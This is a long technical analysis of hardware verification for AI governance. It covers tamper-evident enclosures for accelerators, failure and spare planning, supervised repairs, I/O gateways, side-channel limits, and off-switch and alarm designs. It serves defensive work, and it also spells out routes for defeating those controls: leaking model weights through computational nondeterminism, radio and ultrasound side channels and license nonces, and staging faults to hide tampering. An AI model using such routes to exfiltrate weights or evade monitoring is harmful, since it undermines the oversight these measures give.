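The scheme uses one session key per sender because AI chips often send the same data to many others. An attacker who breaks into one receiver can therefore read everything the sender transmits with that key and forge messages in the sender's name. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of their past messages with a private key that no receiver has. This would expose the forgery, although the attacker could still read the data.

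Encrypting everything takes a lot of processing, which Petrie and Aarne estimate at about 75 simple operations per byte. An H100 exchanges up to 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, and encrypting that traffic would take about 3% of the chip's capacity for 8-bit integer arithmetic. Encrypting all traffic to its memory as well would take another 11%. Rubin has four times the NVLink bandwidth, but NVIDIA lists only about an eighth of the H100's 8-bit integer capacity for it, because newer chips are designed for other number formats. Encrypting Rubin's NVLink traffic at full speed would take 108% of that capacity, so it needs dedicated encryption circuits.

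Such circuits are already common in network cards, some of which encrypt 800 gigabits per second. For NVLink, NVIDIA says that the Vera Rubin rack protects data across its processors, AI chips and the links between them, though it labels its specifications preliminary. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that commercial protections of this kind exclude physical attacks from their threat models, and an operator with the rack in its own building can attempt them.

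If dedicated circuits are too slow, the receivers can authenticate a random sample of messages instead of every one. If they check 1% of messages and an attacker cannot predict which ones, the attacker will probably get away with altering a single message but has less than a 1% chance of altering 500 undetected. Sampling would suit a counter that only has to be roughly right, but it does not protect secrecy.

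Some switches reduce traffic by adding up results from many chips as the data passes through. They can't add encrypted numbers, so they have to decrypt the data first and need the same protection as the accelerators. Enclosing a whole Vera Rubin rack would keep the NVLink switches inside, so only the traffic to other racks would have to be encrypted against wiretaps. According to NVIDIA's figures, that traffic is 28.8 terabytes per second, about a ninth of the NVLink traffic.

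Encryption also can't help if malicious software inside the boundary sends the weights to someone who has the right key. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want a physical limit on how fast data can leave the area where the weights are stored. A one-terabyte model could leave through a single 800-gigabit port in ten seconds, but would take about a year through a link limited to 250 kilobits per second. Chips that train together couldn't work over a link that slow, so the limit has to apply at the outer edge of the whole training cluster.

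## Planning for failures when the enclosure must stay closed

Even if a sealed accelerator gets the coolant, power and data it needs, it may still break. Petrie and Aarne prefer an enclosure that nobody ever reopens. Whether that is practical depends on how often the hardware fails and how many failures need a technician.

### How often accelerators fail

The best-known figures come from Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta used up to 16,384 H100 GPUs (AI chips) and counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. It attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' stacked memory. The report gives the 148 as 30.1% of the total, but the correct share is 35.3%; the counts add up correctly. If all 220 faults had needed a repair, the rate would have been about 9 repairs per 100 GPUs a year.

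Reports on newer fleets give both lower and higher figures. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. GPU computing faults and memory faults caused 30% of them. If each server held eight GPUs, that is about 3 faults per 100 GPUs a year. The figure could be as high as 5, because another 18% of interruptions fell into a category that mixes storage drives with some GPU errors. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports ten GPU faults in 55 days among 504 of the newer B200s. That is equivalent to 13 per 100 GPUs a year, but with so few faults the true rate could be anywhere from 6 to 24.

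Many of these faults clear without anyone touching the hardware. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites two studies in which training was restarted on the same machines. Restarting resolved 22.7% of failures in one study, of 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in the other, of 256 GPUs. Other faults need a GPU reset or a server reboot, which an operator can also do with the lid closed. For Lablup's ten GPU faults, the prescribed first response was to restart the program in two cases, reset the GPU in six and reboot the server in two.

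Faults that keep coming back can require replacing the hardware. GPU memory has spare rows that take over from faulty ones. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, report that engineers at Delta, an academic supercomputer, replace GPUs whose memory repeatedly fails to make this switch. Repeated faults tend to come from a few bad machines. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven servers, and at Lablup's site three of 63 servers accounted for over half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. An operator should therefore run new hardware under heavy load for several weeks to find such machines before anyone seals the hardware in.

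Replacement counts for current accelerators are hard to find. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's hardware failure rate of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing vendor repair. If that is a share of eight-GPU servers, it equals 3 to 7.5 failures per 100 GPUs a year. Three replacements per 100 GPUs a year seems a reasonable planning figure, and nine a pessimistic one. A bad production batch could be worse than either. According to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, GPUs in the Titan supercomputer lasted about 2.8 years on average between 2012 and 2019, which is roughly 30 failures per 100 a year.

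### Cables, power and cooling

GPUs are only part of the maintenance work. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, 2026) studied a ByteDance cluster where 41% of maintenance tickets were about hardware, 13% about the building or its environment, and 46% about software.

Network links rarely fail, but there are many of them. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a monthly failure rate of 0.057% at Alibaba for links between servers and their rack switches. At that rate, a rack with 144 such links would lose about one a year. Some new designs put the optical parts right next to the switch chip, where a technician could not reach them without opening the enclosure. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) models how spare lasers could make such parts last longer, though this is weaker evidence than years of use would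 provide.

The share of failures caused by power problems varies widely between sites. Power supplies caused only three of Meta's 419 interruptions, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attributes most server failures in its cluster to power faults.

Cooling caused two of the 678 interruptions in Meta's later job. That count omits any leak or worn pump that technicians fixed before it stopped the job, so it is a poor measure of how much repair work cooling needs. For illustration, a pump with an average life of 50,000 hours has a 50% chance of failing within four years. With two pumps, either of which could do the work alone, the chance that both fail in that time is still 25%. This is a good reason to keep pumps outside the boundary.

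### How long a sealed unit stays intact

If $N$ accelerators each fail at a rate of $r$ per year, independently of one another, the chance of at least one failure in $t$ years is

$$P = 1-e^{-rNt}$$

| Repairs per 100 GPUs a year | At least one among 8 GPUs in a year | At least one among 72 GPUs in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (planning figure) | 21% | 88% |
| 9 (every Llama 3 GPU and memory fault) | 51% | over 99% |
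| 30 (Titan) | 91% | almost certain |

The Llama 3 row is an upper bound on that cluster's lasting GPU and memory faults, because some of the faults surely cleared after a restart. Even at the planning figure, a sealed 72-chip rack will probably contain a dead chip within a year, so the design has to tolerate dead chips or allow repairs.

### How many spares to build in

Petrie and Aarne suggest putting more accelerators in the enclosure than the operator needs, much as solid-state drives contain spare memory. Suppose an operator needs 64 working GPUs from a 72-GPU rack, which leaves eight spares. Each GPU survives $t$ years with probability $p = e^{-rt}$, so the chance that no more than eight have failed is

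$$\sum_{k=0}^{8}\binom{72}{k}(1-p)^k\,p^{72-k}$$

Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for the most advanced AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears, so four years is a reasonable service life to plan for.

 The chance that at least 64 still work is then:

| Failures per 100 GPUs a year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
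|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 98% | 84% | 57% |
| 9 | 84% | 14% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |

At the planning figure, eight spares are plenty for two years but too few for four. Keeping 64 GPUs running for four years with 95% confidence takes 13 spares, or 77 GPUs in all, which is more than the rack holds. The operator could instead plan on only 59 working GPUs, with 97% confidence of having at least that many. At nine failures per 100 GPUs a year, keeping the rack sealed for four years would mean losing far more capacity.

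Eight spares add 12.5% to the cost of 64 GPUs. As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne think developers could accept a 5% increase if regulations required it, and 20% with strong support from senior leaders. The cost is lower if the software can use every working GPU, because none sits idle as a spare. At the planning figure, the rack would lose an average of about 6% of its capacity over four years. *FailSafe* (2025) describes such software for serving models to users. The software reconfigures itself after each GPU loss and continues with the remaining GPUs.

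### Why the network decides whether spares help

A spare is useful only if it can take over the failed GPU's connections. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack, in which every GPU has a link to each of 18 switch chips. Any GPU in the rack can therefore replace any other.

But the GPUs sit four to a tray, so eight spares amount to only two trays. If one dead GPU forced the operator to shut down its whole tray, the chance of still having 64 working GPUs after two years would drop from 98% to 23%. A buyer should ask for a demonstration that the other three GPUs in a tray keep running when one fails.

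Spare GPUs don't help when a switch fails, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that most of the faults on these links came from switches. Losing one of the 18 switch chips would cut every GPU's bandwidth by an eighteenth, provided the system can run without that chip at all. The buyer should have this tested too.

Google's AI chips, called TPUs, connect to their neighbors in a grid. Petrie and Aarne considered spares harder to use in such a grid because a dead chip leaves a hole in it. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial solution. Google groups the chips into blocks of 64 and joins the blocks through optical switches, which can replace a faulty block with one from anywhere in the machine. The current system, Ironwood, can run four jobs of 32 blocks each and still have 16 blocks to spare.

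Those spares work because Google can repair the faulty blocks. If Ironwood's 9,216 chips failed at the planning figure, and each failure took a whole block out of service, the 16 spare blocks would last about three weeks. A sealed version would need a way to route around single failed chips inside a block.

### Repairs without opening everything

The simplest way to avoid opening the enclosure is to keep parts that need service outside it, as long as they hold no secrets and cannot be used to falsify a measurement. Pumps, power supplies and external cables usually qualify. Switches qualify only if all the traffic through them is encrypted and authenticated, and drives only if all the data on them is encrypted.

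Another option is to seal each tray or server separately and swap the whole unit when a part fails. Operators already keep spare servers for this purpose. Lablup's site had three spares for 60 servers in use, and *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports four for 60, with hardware problems almost every week. A technician can swap a sealed unit without seeing inside it, and the verifier can have it opened later at a trusted repair center. The drawback is that replacing one failed GPU also removes several working ones.

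Otherwise, an inspector has to supervise the opening. A site with 100,000 GPUs would need about 3,000 replacements a year at the planning figure, or eight a day, so inspectors would have to be on site almost constantly. Spares reduce the number of openings. If each of the site's 1,400 racks ran on its spares for two years before anyone opened it, there would be about 700 openings a year, and technicians could replace about four dead GPUs at each.

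Failure prediction could help inspectors plan their visits. Sun and colleagues' system gave a median warning of 17 to 36 hours, depending on the type of fault. But for failures of the memory's spare-row mechanism, it predicted only 42% in testing, and 39% of its alerts were false. A prediction is a good reason to move work off a GPU, but it isn't reliable enough to justify breaking a seal.

### How repairs can hide tampering

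Every opening gives the operator a chance to alter a counter or add a component while the seal is legitimately off. The operator can also invent faults to get more openings. Even if the true failure rate stayed constant, replacements at the 100,000-GPU site would typically vary by about 55 from year to year by chance, so 100 invented faults among 3,000 real ones would be hard to detect. The verifier also doesn't know the true rate to within a factor of three.

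The verifier should base its approval on an error record signed inside the enclosure, because the usual error codes come from driver software on the host computer, which the operator controls. Testing a random sample of the removed parts would also help, although a part that passes doesn't prove fraud. Some faults are intermittent, and Salpekar and colleagues needed up to several days to find the cause of some corrupted calculations. The verifier should look more closely at a site whose removed parts pass far more often than those from similar sites.

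Removed parts can also carry secrets out of the building. A broken drive may still hold model weights, and a broken accelerator may still contain its signing key. Operators cannot always erase them first. In Meta's later job, for example, a firmware bug left some drives read-only. Drives should therefore hold only encrypted data, with the key stored elsewhere, and the verifier should cancel a failed accelerator's signing key before the part leaves the rack.

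The operator won't want an inspector to take away a failed drive that may contain its model, and the verifier won't want the operator to keep a failed accelerator that it could study or repair in secret. They could store such parts on site in a container sealed by both sides, test them there, and destroy them with both sides present. Warranty returns would have to wait until the test is done, and parts that hold secrets could not be returned at all.

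### A supervised repair, step by step

The following procedure adapts the nuclear practices described earlier to a rack of accelerators. Nobody appears to have tested such a procedure on AI hardware.

| Step | What happens | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Try remote fixes | The operator restarts the program, resets the GPU and reboots the server | Signed error record and the result of each attempt |
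| 2. Switch to a spare | The operator disables the failed GPU and leaves the rack closed | Serial number, time and counter reading |
| 3. Request an opening | The operator declares the fault, the parts and the people involved | Dated declaration and the verifier's approval |
| 4. Check the closed rack | The inspector examines the seals and reads the counters; the operator then clears the model weights | Seal images, counter readings and confirmation of the erasure |
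| 5. Open and remove | A technician removes only the declared parts while the inspector and a camera watch | Video, names, and times of opening and removal |
| 6. Secure the old parts | Both sides seal them in a container, and the verifier cancels their keys | Serial numbers, seal numbers and list of canceled keys |
| 7. Fit the new parts | The inspector picks them at random from a sealed stock and sets a few others aside for examination | Serial numbers and the origin of each part |
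| 8. Examine the interior | The inspector compares it with the reference images, including areas the technician didn't need to touch | New images and an explanation of every difference |
| 9. Reseal | The inspector fits new seals, and the verifier authorizes new keys and a new enclosure fingerprint | Seal numbers, key certificates, reference measurements and starting counter readings |
| 10. Dispose of the old parts | Both sides test a sample, then destroy any part that may hold secrets | Test results and a signed record of destruction |

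If the inspector cannot explain a difference she found in step 8, she should not approve step 9. The rack then stays out of service, or runs with its readings treated as unverified, until specialists examine it. If no inspector can come when a GPU fails, the operator stops after step 2 and continues on the remaining spares.

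## Choosing how much hardware to put inside one boundary

How often inspectors have to attend such a repair depends largely on how much hardware the seal surrounds. Nobody has to remove a seal around a single chip, because the operator discards it with the dead chip, but technicians pass through a boundary around a whole hall every day. The table below compares five boundaries for a site built from Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

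| Boundary | What an intruder can reach without crossing it | Links that need encryption | Who has to build it | Can it be added to existing hardware? | What one breach yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | Board, cooler, power circuits, all cables | Every link that leaves the package | The chip maker | No | 1 chip |
| Accelerator board | Network cards, drives, cables between boards | NVLink and the links to network cards and drives | The board maker, or a specialist with its help | Possibly, if a cover fits around the cooler and connectors | 2 chips |
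| Server | Cables and switches in the rack | NVLink and network cables | The server maker or an outside specialist | Yes, with new front and rear panels | 4 chips |
| Rack | Cables between racks | Network cables to other racks | The rack maker or the data center's builder | Yes | 72 chips and their switches |
| Hall | Data lines, power feeds and pipes outside | Lines that leave the hall | Operator and verifier together | Yes | Potentially every chip |

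### Small boundaries need the chip maker

Only the chip maker can fit a boundary between the chip and its cooler and around the connections underneath. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that getting such changes into every leading accelerator design would take one to four years. Older chips would stay useful for some time after that, so protected hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years in total to displace them.

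In return, the protection starts at the factory, and an attacker would probably need a focused ion beam to get through it. But the verifier has to trust the factory. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that checking an advanced chip for backdoors would mean watching its design and manufacture, where companies guard their most valuable secrets.

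An outside firm can do more with a server. Petrie and Aarne suggest plugging a monitoring processor into a spare card slot, or replacing the network card with one that does the monitoring. Such an add-on would be easier for an attacker to separate from the accelerator than a circuit on the chip itself. It also does nothing about accelerators diverted before it is installed.

### Large boundaries are quicker to build

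Racks come in standard sizes, so a builder can enclose one without knowing much about the chips inside. But the enclosure is much larger. The mesh described earlier used 25 meters of copper line to cover 100 cm². A rack 60 cm wide, 2.2 m high and 1.1 m deep has a surface of 8.8 m², so the same mesh would need 22 km of line, and a flaw anywhere along it could let someone in.

Each rack also has more cables and pipes passing through its wall than a single server does, and more parts that can fail. Every repair brings in another technician. But NVLink traffic stays inside the rack, so it needs no encryption.

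### Two views of the best size

Petrie and Aarne want the enclosure to protect a monitoring processor close to the accelerators. In their view, putting more accelerators in one enclosure means that more of them can fail inside it and that an attacker gets more of them from a single breach. They still accept larger enclosures as a way to deploy sooner.

Harack and colleagues put much of the monitoring equipment between the enclosures. They favor sealing a "pod" of dozens to hundreds of chips that work on the same job and using a gateway to record what goes in and out. The chips inside can then be old or untrusted. A pod is a convenient unit because it is large enough to run a whole model, so the traffic at its edge is recognizable as work such as a user's question and the model's answer.

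The two reports differ most on repairs. Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to reopen an enclosure, whereas Harack and colleagues would have an inspector watch each repair, and they leave the cost for later study. At the eight repairs a day calculated earlier for a 100,000-chip site, their pods would need spares too. A gateway also gives the verifier no control over chips that the owner disconnects from it, but a key-erasing enclosure around the accelerator could still disable them.

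Harack and colleagues also describe using a shipping container, which is between a rack and a hall in size. After both sides inspected and sealed it, the owner, perhaps a military, could move it to a secret location. The owner would have to bring it back for inspection if it stopped sending signals for too long, and also for any repair. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative.

### The hall as an enclosure

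The boundary can be an entire hall. In the scheme Harack and colleagues describe, inspectors first confirm that the building matches its plans and contains only the declared hardware, connected as declared. Monitoring the doors and staff then keeps that knowledge current. Inspectors return when the operator wants to change hardware, when the verifier demands a visit, and at random times.

Inside the boundary, cameras, radar, microphones and vibration sensors could detect someone opening a server. Harack and colleagues claim that such monitoring, done correctly, would not affect the operator's security, but they also list microphones and vibration sensors among the channels that could leak secrets. The operator should therefore be allowed to examine every sensor design, and the raw recordings should stay on site.

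The operator and the verifier both have reasons to want checks at the doors. Baker and colleagues suggest that someone the operator trusts should check departing staff for unauthorized storage devices. The verifier cares more about accelerators and tools, which are much easier to carry out than the missiles START inspectors watched for.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would require continuous on-site verification at declared sites. It acknowledges that power draw, heat and network traffic measured from outside give only clues about what a data center is doing. It would probably combine cameras, on-chip mechanisms and inspectors to provide reasonable assurance. Ansari considers physical inspection ready to use now, but labor-intensive and no substitute for continuous monitoring.

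### Recording everything that enters and leaves

A guarded hall still has data lines. Harack and colleagues propose cutting them entirely, recording all traffic on them, or encrypting the traffic with keys from both sides so that neither can read it alone. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, worked out a design for recording:

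1. Every fiber between the hall and the outside world passes through a gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet's header that could hide a message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either. Where it needs random values, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.
3. The gateway computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy, so it can check that nothing else is leaving.
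4. The verifier later picks some of the hashes. The operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it produces the same hash.

The operator has to store all this data. For 100,000 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, Cankaya and colleagues calculate a worst case of 1,260 petabytes a year. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center.

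The main remaining leak is through the model's answers. Repeating a computation doesn't always give the same result, so the checkers have to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide data in those differences. In the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and Cankaya and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that this is feasible. They have not built the gateway, although other teams have built its main components.

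### Hidden devices and signals

The gateway is useful only if data cannot leave any other way, and Cankaya and colleagues leave it to others to ensure that. This is a serious problem because the operator built the hall and could have hidden a transmitter in a server or a fiber in a wall. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States, surveys the ways data could get out. In one experiment, ordinary computer memory sent 100,000 bits per second by radio through 15 cm of concrete. In another, ultrasound carried 17 million bits per second through 6 cm of steel.

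MIRI's answer is to limit such signals rather than try to eliminate them. The highest rate at which any channel can carry information is

$$C = B\,\log_2(1+S/N)$$

where $B$ is the range of frequencies available, $S$ the strength of the signal and $N$ the strength of the noise. To hold a radio channel 1 GHz wide to 1,000 bits per second, the defender has to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Metal walls and filters weaken the signal, and a jammer adds noise. Sensors that know the jammer's pattern can subtract it and listen for anything left over, while inspectors look for transmitters.

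The proposed design puts these defenses around groups of eight racks, or 576 chips. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group, at most about 0.5% of the price of the racks. That estimate excludes guards and inspections, which could cost much more. Taking apart ten racks to search for hidden devices could destroy $40 million of hardware. The estimates come from three weeks of research, and nobody has yet tried to defeat a prototype.

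At 5,000 bits per second, leaking a model with 70 billion parameters would take over three years. But a 100,000-chip site would have 174 such groups. If each could leak at that rate and all the signals got out of the building, the same model would leak in about a week. The limit should therefore apply to the whole hall. Even one group could leak a 256-bit signing key in a twentieth of a second, so keys need their own protected module inside the hall.

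### When a second boundary helps

A monitored hall makes a sealed server harder to attack because it limits the attacker's tools and time. The operator would have to bring a focused ion beam past the guards, or remove the server and return it without anyone noticing.

The sealed server can then be simpler. *Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs*, a comment on an online forum, describes a scenario in which accelerators are kept in something like a military base. The enclosure would only have to slow an attacker down, so it could be easy to maintain, and detecting the breach would become more important. But if the guards work for the suspected state, or if that state expels the inspectors, only the server's own enclosure still protects it.

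As with two kinds of seal, two layers help most if they don't share a flaw. Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance of getting past the hall's monitoring unnoticed and a 10% chance of opening a server unnoticed. If the two are independent, the chance of doing both is 1%. If there is also a 5% chance of a single flaw that defeats both layers, the chance of doing both rises to about 6%, and improving either layer without fixing the shared flaw hardly reduces it.

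Such shared flaws are easy to introduce by accident. The door cameras and the server sensors may both report over a network that the operator can interrupt, or one bribed inspector may be responsible for both. Harack and colleagues propose gateways at the edge of the hall and around each pod, so that an attacker would have to defeat at least two. But if both gateways run the same firmware on the same processor, one bug may let an attacker defeat both. The verifier should buy the gateways from different suppliers and have separate teams check them.

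### A site with 100,000 accelerators

Suppose the site has 100,000 AI chips in 72-chip racks, and 3% of the chips need replacing each year. An operator planning an illegal training run has to alter 2,048 chips, as many as DeepSeek used. The verifier wants a 95% chance of detecting the tampering in one round of random inspections, and she notices it in half of the altered enclosures she examines.

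| Boundary | Enclosures | Breaches needed | Random inspections per round | Openings or swaps a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | 100,000 | 2,048 | about 290 | No openings; 3,000 dead chips leave sealed |
| Accelerator board | 50,000 | 1,024 | about 290 | About 3,000 boards swapped |
| Server | 25,000 | 512 | about 290 | About 3,000 servers swapped |
| Rack | 1,389 | 29 | about 270 | About 700 openings, if spares last two years |
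| Hall | 1 | 1 | Continuous monitoring | 36,500 entries, if 100 people enter once a day |

The number of inspections barely changes from level to level below the hall, because the operator has to alter about 2% of the enclosures at each one. The work per inspection changes more. To look at a chip package, an inspector has to open the server and remove the cooler. She can examine a rack from outside, but its larger surface makes tampering easier to miss. The operator's labor changes even more than the inspector's. If each breach took a skilled team two days, breaching 29 racks would take two months, 512 servers nearly three years, and 2,048 chip packages 11 years.

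That favors sealing each server, and the repairs are manageable. If a trusted repair center returned each server within two weeks, about 115 would be away at any time, or roughly 0.5% of the site's capacity. With sealed racks that technicians open every two years, about 3% of the chips would be dead at any time. But sealed servers need encrypted NVLink connections, which require dedicated circuits the verifier has reason to trust.

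For hardware that lacks trusted link encryption, the rack is the better boundary. The rack must be inside a monitored hall, because two months of work on 29 racks is too little to deter a state by itself. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes about five people, so four posts would need about 20. MIRI's defenses against hidden signals would add $6 million to $26 million in parts. When the operator buys new servers with trusted link encryption, the parties can move the seals from the racks to the servers and keep the monitored hall.

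## Choosing what happens when tampering is detected

Wherever the parties draw the boundary, they also have to agree on what a device should do when its sensors detect an intruder. It can erase its keys, disable its chips, or report the tampering and keep running.

| | Erase keys | Disable the hardware | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it prevents | Theft of secrets and forged reports | Further use of the chips | Tampering that nobody discovers |
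| How fast it must act | Before the intruder reaches the key memory, often within milliseconds | Before the intruder can cut off the disabling circuit, often within milliseconds | In time for somebody to intervene, from minutes to days |
| Can the parties reverse it? | Yes, with an examination and new keys | Only if the chip lacks something that the manufacturer can restore | There is nothing to reverse |
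| What the attacker keeps | Chips that may still work | Dead chips, and any secrets still in memory | Everything |

Erasing the keys protects encrypted model weights and prevents further valid attestation, but the chips may still be able to compute. Suppose a state leaves an agreement and opens the enclosures around 2,048 chips, and every enclosure erases its keys as designed. If the chips can run without those keys, the state can wire them together and train a model the size of DeepSeek's in 56 days.

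Erasing keys enforces a limit on use only if the chip cannot run without the erased keys, as with IBM's 4769 card. Disabling the chip stops it from running but may leave the signing key intact in a separate memory. A device that must both protect secrets and enforce a limit therefore needs to erase its keys and disable the chip.

### Ways to make a chip unusable

The mildest method is to withhold something the chip needs. Tampering destroys the key to the chip's firmware, or to the calibration data for its circuits, and the manufacturer can revive the chip by supplying a new copy. As described earlier, one leaked copy of the firmware would unlock every device. Calibration data that differ from chip to chip would be harder to leak in bulk, but an attacker who learned the manufacturer's tuning procedure could produce new data for each chip.

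The other methods that Petrie and Aarne list are permanent:

- Antifuses are tiny switches that start open and close for good when a high voltage passes through them. A designer could scatter thousands or millions of them across a chip that works only while they are in the right pattern. This has to be part of the chip's design, so nobody can add it to existing accelerators.
- Capacitors outside the chip could charge during normal operation and, on an alarm, release a voltage high enough to damage it. This takes only simple additions to the circuit board, which makes it the best candidate for existing hardware. Capacitors slowly lose their charge, so a spare unit in a warehouse would need a battery to keep them ready.
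- A reactive material on the chip's surface could produce enough heat to destroy the circuits underneath. Petrie and Aarne call this approach more experimental.

Some self-destructing chips are past the proposal stage. 3DTested's *Researchers reveal chips that commit 'circuit suicide'* reports that a University of Vermont team presented chips that combine a PUF with self-destruction. An AI accelerator is much larger and more expensive than most chips, so a buyer would still want to see the method work on one.

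Destructive methods also endanger people. A technician could touch a charged capacitor, and a reactive material could start a fire or fill a hall with smoke. Carriers and insurers might treat accelerators containing such a material as hazardous goods. Antifuses avoid most of these problems because the damage stays inside the chip.

Liability is equally awkward, because if a faulty sensor destroys an accelerator, the operator could blame the sensor's maker, the chip maker or the verifier who demanded the mechanism. The agreement should name who pays before anyone installs the mechanism. It should also base compensation on the accelerator's current value, because an operator who received the original price would profit from staging accidents with its oldest chips.

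### Authorization blocks spread across the chip

A chip that needs regular permission to run can stop working when that permission lapses, instead of destroying itself. CNAS proposed a security module that blocks a chip unless it has valid firmware and, where applicable, a valid operating license. Petrie (2024) suggested a quicker version in firmware for chips that already have common security features. Both put the check in one place, where one successful attack might remove it.

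Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, instead spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as routing data left or right, and works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so its part of the chip doesn't work.
2. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the authority that issues licenses.
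3. The authority signs a license for that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops again.

This is a dead man's switch, which acts when a signal stops arriving. Petrie chose it because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a chip that may be in an unknown, shielded building without an internet connection.

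The blocks store only a public key for checking licenses, so they hold no secret for an intruder to steal. To use the chip without permission, the intruder would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Petrie also proposes mixing several block designs, including some without cryptography, so that no single flaw disables them all.

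This also changes what a tamper sensor has to do, because an inspector who finds a broken seal can investigate before asking the authority to withhold the next license. The owner can still use the chip until the current license runs out. A three-day license would leave time for about 5% of a 56-day training run, and a 30-day license for more than half.

Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so chips can keep running through a network failure. But the allowance resets to zero whenever a chip loses power. If a site lost power and its network together, its chips would stay idle until someone restored contact, perhaps by satellite or by carrying the numbers out on a storage device.

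The random numbers are also a way to leak data. Each renewal sends out about 10 kilobytes per chip, according to Petrie, so 100,000 chips renewing twice a day would send 2 gigabytes daily. Nobody outside could tell a truly random number from an encrypted piece of a model. Leaking a one-terabyte model this way would take 500 days, but a signing key would fit into a single renewal.

The blocks could also make chips less reliable, because a chip needs every block to work. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a year, 10,000 blocks per chip would cause about 1% of chips to fail annually, on top of the 3% assumed earlier. Petrie expects ordinary chip-design methods to control this risk.

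The 2025 paper describes a design and reports no finished chip. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) cites *Security Block Architecture*, a code repository that Petrie and Drotos published in 2026, so work has continued. Ansari puts hardware off-switches in his "requires R&D" category, which covers plausible mechanisms without working prototypes. Petrie mainly aims to defend against a secret billion-dollar project outside government. He treats defending against a state with physical access to the chips as a more ambitious goal.

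### Reporting by regular messages

Petrie and Aarne propose regular "all OK" messages, which work because the operator can block them but can't forge them without the signing key. The verifier therefore has to treat a missing message as an alarm, or the operator could hide any intrusion by unplugging the network.

Like the status reports from IBM's cards, each message needs a time, a serial number and, where possible, a fresh random number from the verifier. If an alarm erases the signing key, the messages stop automatically.

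Outages cause false alarms. Suppose a site loses its connection four times a year, for two hours on average, with exponentially distributed durations. If the verifier reacts after one hour of silence, she'll get about 2.4 false alarms a year, each covering every device on the site. If she waits 12 hours, she'll get about one a century, but an intruder has 12 hours before anyone reacts.

Devices can reduce this problem by signing and storing messages during an outage. When the connection returns, the verifier checks that each device's series is complete. The operator can't fill a gap afterwards, since only the device has the key. For hardware that is often offline, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes attestation whenever it is connected, along with periodic reauthorization and inspections.

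Ordinary breakdowns may cause more silence than outages do. At the planning figure given earlier, eight accelerators fail each day at a site with 100,000. If a fault also silences the monitoring circuit, somebody has to match that silence to a declared repair.

Reporting is also the response US lawmakers are closest to requiring. The proposed Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and notify the government if they suspect any have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defense bill, which was not yet law.

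### What false alarms cost

Suppose a site has 100,000 enclosures with one accelerator each, and each enclosure averages one false alarm per 1,000 years. The site would average 100 false alarms a year. If every alarm destroys an accelerator, and each accelerator costs the $30,000 that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100, the site would lose $3 million a year.

If the alarm only erases keys, the verifier can examine the device and re-enroll it with new keys. Suppose this costs $2,000 and keeps the accelerator out of service for two weeks. An accelerator that loses its value evenly over four years loses about $290 in those two weeks. The total is roughly $2,300 per alarm, or $230,000 a year.

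| Case | False alarms | Loss with re-enrollment | Loss with destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 enclosure-years | 100 a year | $0.23 million a year | $3 million a year |
| 23 per 1,000 enclosure-years | 2,300 a year | $5.3 million a year | $69 million a year |
| One cooling failure affecting 10,000 enclosures | 10,000 at once | at least $23 million | $300 million |

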